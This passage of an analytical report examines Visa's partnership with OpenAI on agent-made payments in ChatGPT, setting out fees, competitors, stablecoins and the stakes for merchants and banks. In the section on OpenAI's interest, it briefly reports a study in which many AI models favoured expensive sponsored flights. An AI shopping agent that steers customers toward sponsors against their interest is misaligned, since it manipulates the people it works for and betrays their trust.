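| Network fees | Visa | Issuers and acquirers | Visa charges these on ordinary payments. The companies have not disclosed a special rate. |
| Interchange fee | The card's issuer | The acquirer, which passes the cost on to the merchant | Visa sets the default rates. The companies have not disclosed a separate one. |
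| Commission | OpenAI | Merchants | OpenAI reportedly takes none for now. |
| Advertising | OpenAI | Sellers | Visa and OpenAI did not mention it in June. |
| Fraud and identity services | Visa | Banks, acquirers and merchants | Visa has announced tools for agent purchases but not what it earns from them. |

One of the two companies may also be paying the other. Visa gives clients incentives to use its network, and it told investors in July that the cost of these incentives had risen 18% in a year. Visa may have offered OpenAI similar incentives, or OpenAI may be paying for Visa's tools. The companies have kept these terms private.

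### What a $150 sale earns

A merchant selling a $150 pair of headphones through Instant Checkout would have paid a $6 commission, at the reported 4% rate, on top of the usual cost of accepting a card.

That usual cost varies widely. In a May talk to investors, published as Visa's *Bernstein Strategic Decisions Conference* (2026), McInerney said that debit cards were relatively cheap for American merchants to accept, and that credit cards cost much less in some other countries. The table again uses illustrative rates for an American credit card, with a total of 2.5% that includes 2% for interchange.

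| Share of the $150 | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet today |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commission | $6.00 | Nothing |
| Issuer's interchange fee | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Acquirer's share, before it pays Visa | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| What the merchant keeps | $140.25 | $146.25 |

Visa's share is small. Hobart-Williams reports revenue of nearly $46 billion and 281 billion processed transactions for fiscal 2026, which works out at about 16 cents each. (Visa's more familiar figure of over 300 billion includes payments that other networks process. On that broader count, Visa had 329 billion transactions in fiscal 2025 and earned about 12 cents on each.)

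The 16-cent average is probably too low for these headphones. Visa charges partly by the value of a payment, and its average transaction is only about $45, according to Forestell in Visa's *Wolfe Research FinTech Forum* (2026). From April to June, Visa earned $11.6 billion on just over $4 trillion of payments, or about 0.29%. At that rate, it would earn 44 cents on a $150 sale, or 29 cents without its income from services such as fraud screening. The issuer would still earn several times as much as Visa.

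### Will agents buy enough to matter?

Visa's case to investors depends on agents buying a lot, paying by card, and making many purchases that Visa would not otherwise have processed.

There is little evidence yet that agents will buy much. In May, McInerney expressed "deep conviction" that agentic commerce would be important, but called it "still very early". PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported much the same view in September. In October, McInerney expected the business to remain very small for another year.

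For now, Visa's growth comes from sources other than the ChatGPT deal. Its revenue rose 13% to $12.14 billion in the July to September quarter, according to Morningstar's *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026). The company credited higher spending on its cards, more transactions and more cross-border payments.

By a rough calculation, AI agents still account for little of Visa's revenue. Mastercard estimated in its report that agents take part in 0.4% of online transactions. If the same share applied to all Visa payments, agents would account for about 1.1 billion of them a year. At 16 cents each, those payments would bring in $180 million, or 0.4% of Visa's revenue. This estimate is generous, because many Visa payments are made in physical shops and many agent purchases would replace ordinary ones. To raise its revenue by 1%, Visa would need roughly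 $160 billion of additional spending.

Businesses may start using agents before shoppers do. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to bring in significant revenue. In March, Forestell described adding suppliers, handling invoices and matching payments to them as "still painful". He said Ramp, a company that manages business spending, was giving AI agents virtual Visa cards to pay invoices.

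Invoices seem a more promising market than headphones, since the buyer has already agreed what to pay and to whom. But a supplier used to bank transfers may not want to accept a card. If accepting one costs 2.5% in total, the supplier would pay $250 on a $10,000 invoice. Visa may have to accept lower fees to win these payments, and success with invoices would be little evidence that people want to shop through ChatGPT.

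### Will agents pay by card?

Forestell thinks developers building shopping agents will probably choose cards over "something experimental". He argues that they need a way to pay that works with the customer's bank and at most shops, and that customers already trust their cards and like the rewards.

McInerney added in May that card users know they can return a wrong item and get their money back. That argument is good when the shop sends the wrong headphones but much weaker when the agent orders them, because Visa's October rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent does.

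Several of Visa's rivals are also its partners, so a purchase through a rival's service can still earn Visa a fee.

| Alternative | How Visa could lose the payment | How Visa could still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard and American Express | The customer adds one of their cards to the wallet instead | It could still sell services to the bank or merchant |
| PayPal | The customer pays from a PayPal balance or bank account | The customer pays through PayPal with a Visa card |
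| Stripe | Its Link wallet competes for the customer's stored payment details | The stored card is a Visa card |
| Google's shopping and payment protocols | They make it easier to offer other ways to pay | The agent uses them to pay with a Visa card |
| Stablecoins | The agent pays the merchant directly | The customer spends them with a Visa card |
| Bank transfers | The money goes straight from one account to another | It could still sell fraud screening |

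Mastercard is Visa's closest rival. In June, the Associated Press described Mastercard's shopping features as smaller in scale than Visa's. By November, Mastercard was in ChatGPT Wallet alongside Visa, apparently on equal terms. The OpenAI deal therefore gives Visa little advantage over Mastercard, but it does avoid a serious disadvantage. If ChatGPT accepted only Mastercard, Visa cardholders would need a Mastercard to use the wallet.

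Stripe and Google are harder to classify. Stripe runs its own wallet for agents, but Forestell said in March that Stripe was also building Visa Intelligent Commerce into its systems. He described Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol as standards for sharing stock information and organising a shopping task. Visa wants its own payment standards to work with whichever of them succeeds, and Forestell admitted he didn't know which would. This makes sense for Visa, because it can earn from a purchase in Gemini as easily as from one in ChatGPT.

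Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Harshita Rawat, the analyst who interviewed McInerney in May, said some investors thought stablecoins might suit very small payments between agents better than cards. A coding agent might pay two cents for a stock photo, for example, far less than the 16 cents Visa earns on an average transaction.

Visa proposes to charge less for such payments and combine them, so that 500 two-cent purchases become a single $10 payment. It has already adjusted its prices for subway fares and vending machines. But those payments are a dollar or more, so they don't prove that cards would work for payments of a fraction of a cent.

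McInerney's main objections to stablecoins are that payments are instant and irreversible and that few shops accept them. These drawbacks matter when buying a $150 pair of headphones, but hardly at all when buying a two-cent photo. Visa is also preparing in case stablecoins succeed. It has 150 to 160 programmes that let people spend stablecoins with a Visa card, and in July it said it had joined a group that plans to issue a new stablecoin, Open USD.

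Customers choose the card in ChatGPT Wallet, which supports Visa's view that buyers will decide how their agents pay. But OpenAI decides which kinds of payment customers can choose from.

### Will the purchases be additional?

Visa gains almost nothing when an agent buys the headphones if the customer would have bought them with the same Visa card anyway. Forestell told investors in March to avoid a "zero-sum mindset", and both executives gave reasons to expect extra business.

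Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects agents to split up purchases. He gave the example of a customer who would once have bought four items from one merchant. An agent looking for the best deals might buy them from four merchants, in four transactions. Visa charges partly per transaction, so it would earn more even if the customer spent no more.

In support, Forestell said that Visa's average transaction has fallen from around $55 to around $45 since 2015, while the number of transactions has tripled. But these figures imply that total spending grew to about two and a half times its 2015 level. If people had only split the same spending into smaller payments, the number of transactions would have risen by 22%. Most of Visa's growth therefore came from more money moving onto its cards, and agents would have to bring in new spending to repeat it.

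Shoppers may not want their orders split, which Walmart saw as one reason Instant Checkout sold little. An agent that saves $3 by buying from four shops could easily spend more than that on delivery.

Visa also hopes more payments will succeed. McInerney said tokens raise banks' approval rate for payments by about five percentage points on average. If that held for agents, about 50 more payments per thousand would go through. Some customers would otherwise have tried again with another Visa card, so Visa would gain fewer than 50. Banks may also be more cautious about agents than about familiar customers.

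Visa is more likely to gain new business from payments that cards don't carry today, such as an invoice now paid by paper cheque or a two-cent photo that nobody would have bought by hand. McInerney went too far in saying that purchases of computing power and images by agents "don't exist today", because developers already buy both. An agent's purchases of computing power by the minute may only replace a monthly bill that the developer already pays by card.

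Both executives also expect AI agents to make the economy grow faster. Forestell gave a range of 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points of GDP growth and called it the consensus, while McInerney's examples started at 0.5. Faster growth would help Visa because people would spend more, but they could do that without letting an agent pay. The forecasts are therefore a poor measure of what the OpenAI deal is worth, even if they are a reason for optimism about Visa as a whole.

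### Fraud and identity services

Visa may find it easier to earn money from managing the risks of agent purchases than from processing the payments. From April to June, Visa made $3.8 billion, almost a third of its revenue, from what it calls value-added services, which range from fraud scoring to consulting. That was 34% more than a year earlier, but marketing work for the football World Cup, higher prices and an acquisition all contributed, so the increase doesn't show that agents are creating demand.

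Forestell said in March that agent transactions would be "riskier" and "way more complicated", and that "in a way, this is made for us". Online payments already lead clients to buy more of these services than payments in shops do. A bank unsure whether an agent is genuine has a reason to buy identity checks, and a merchant may pay to find out whether agents can use its website. When it reported results in July, Visa included its agent tools for merchants in one of its services businesses.

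Visa could keep some of this income even if agents paid in other ways, because it sells certain services for payments that don't use cards. But Forestell said two-thirds of Visa's value-added services were attached to transactions in its own processing system, so most of that business would also be at risk if agents stopped using Visa cards.

### OpenAI's interest

OpenAI could earn much more than Visa from each sale if it brought back a commission. At 4%, it would make $6 on the headphones, about 14 times Visa's estimated 44 cents.

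To earn $1 billion a year from 4% of sales, OpenAI would need customers to buy $25 billion of goods a year through ChatGPT. That is about $250 for each of ChatGPT's nearly 100 million paying users, most of whom can't use the wallet yet.

The wallet may also make a commission harder to collect. Merchants had to join Instant Checkout, so OpenAI could make the fee a condition of joining. A merchant that receives an ordinary card payment from a dot may have no agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could sign separate contracts with large retailers, but it would lose some of the advantage of a wallet that works at existing checkouts.

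Subscriptions are a simpler source of income, since only paying users can have dots. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as a 4% commission on $6,000 of purchases. If the wallet persuades even a modest number of people to subscribe or stay subscribed, OpenAI might not need a commission on their purchases.

OpenAI could also earn money from a ChatGPT credit card, which would fit with the credit products Visa mentioned in June. The card's issuer would earn the $3 interchange fee on the headphones and could pass part of it to OpenAI. Merchants would not see a new fee, but they would fund OpenAI's share through their usual card costs.

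Advertising would be the most awkward way for OpenAI to earn from the deal. OpenAI already influences what people buy through features such as Shopping Research, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026), compiles buyer's guides from product details, reviews and prices. Sellers would probably pay well to have an agent favour their headphones, but the customer wants the best pair for the money. In the Princeton and University of Washington study, many of the models favoured expensive sponsored flights. If OpenAI's agents favoured sponsors too, the company could lose customers' trust just as it asked them to stop checking each purchase.

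OpenAI has not said which of these it will choose. Marco Mahrus, its head of partnerships for commerce, said in Visa's June release that agents would help people with "more complex transactions", but did not say how OpenAI would make money from them. Chaya Nayak's job covers both monetization and payments, so OpenAI evidently sees a connection between the two.

OpenAI also had a reason to announce a famous partner in June. Two days before the deal, it said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Schisgall. Prospective investors would want to know how the company could earn more from its users. The timing may be a coincidence, since Visa made the announcement at its own annual event.

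### What merchants could gain and lose

Merchants could gain customers who would never have found their websites. A small shop with the best price on headphones might make more sales if agents compare every offer. Merchants that accept payments through ChatGPT Wallet also avoid the 4% commission for now and keep their own checkout.

Merchants are more afraid of losing their relationship with the customer. Kumar Senthil, who runs firmly.ai, a company that helps merchants sell through agents, told SiliconANGLE that successful merchants would make their products easy for agents to buy while keeping control of prices, checkout and delivery. He has a commercial interest in this view, but large retailers made similar complaints about Instant Checkout.

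A merchant that keeps its own checkout still learns what the customer bought and where to send it. But it could lose add-on sales, because an agent told to buy headphones should ignore the cases and speakers on the same website.

In McInerney's example of four purchases from four merchants, Visa gains three extra transactions, but the shop that would have sold all four items loses three of those sales. Each shop also has to pack and ship its own parcel. If each shop's payment company charges a fixed 30 cents per order plus a percentage, the four shops together pay $1.20 in fixed fees, while a single shop would have paid 30 cents.

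Merchants could refuse agents, as Amazon and United Airlines do, but that is easier for a company that customers will visit anyway. A small headphones shop that blocks ChatGPT may lose the sale to a competitor.

### What banks could gain and lose

The card's issuer stands to gain the most from an extra $150 sale, earning $3 in interchange at the assumed 2% rate. But if an agent purchase replaces an ordinary one on the same card, the issuer earns nothing extra and may face a more difficult dispute. Absorbing one $150 fraud would wipe out the interchange from 50 such sales, so issuing banks have a direct interest in how Visa's rules assign losses.

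Banks will also compete to supply the card that customers store in the wallet. Someone who adds only one card will use it for everything the agent buys there. American Express has an advantage because it has promised to cover certain agent mistakes. A bank that issues Visa cards could make a similar promise, but it would have to pay for those mistakes.

Agents might eventually choose between a customer's cards. In March, Darrin Peller, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked Forestell whether that was a risk. Forestell replied that a customer would soon replace an agent that ignored card rewards, though he allowed for "a little bit of optimization". Even a little could hurt banks, because few people bother to always pick the card with the best reward. If an agent did, banks would have to pay more in rewards or lose the purchase to another bank.

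A ChatGPT credit card would help the bank that issued it, mostly at the expense of other banks. Visa would earn fees whichever bank issued the card, as long as it was a Visa card.

### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for the agentic commerce market vary too widely to show who will earn what. According to Hobart-Williams, some analysts expect it to be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, while others expect a tiny fraction of that. Part of the gap may come from differences in what they count.

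| What happens | Sales influenced by AI | Sales in which an agent takes part | Payments started by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT recommends headphones and the customer buys them on the shop's website | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| An agent fills the basket and the customer pays | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| An agent pays with the customer's card | Counted | Counted | Counted |

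The definition matters a great deal to Visa. If agents started $5 trillion of payments, Visa carried them all and all of them were new business, it would earn about $14.5 billion a year at its current average of 0.29%, almost a third of its present revenue. Forecasts should not assume all of this, since Visa has competitors and many of those purchases would happen anyway.

If the $5 trillion includes every sale that AI influenced, and agents start the payment for only 1% of it, they would make $50 billion of payments. That 1% is close to the ratio between Mastercard's and Salesforce's estimates, though the two are hard to compare. Visa would earn at most $145 million from the $50 billion. OpenAI could earn $2 billion from the same purchases, but only if all of them went through ChatGPT and merchants accepted the 4% commission they disliked before.

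Forecasts can also differ because one covers the United States and another the whole world, or because only one includes purchases by businesses. Those purchases could make up most of a total, since a single $10,000 invoice is worth about as much as 67 pairs of $150 headphones.
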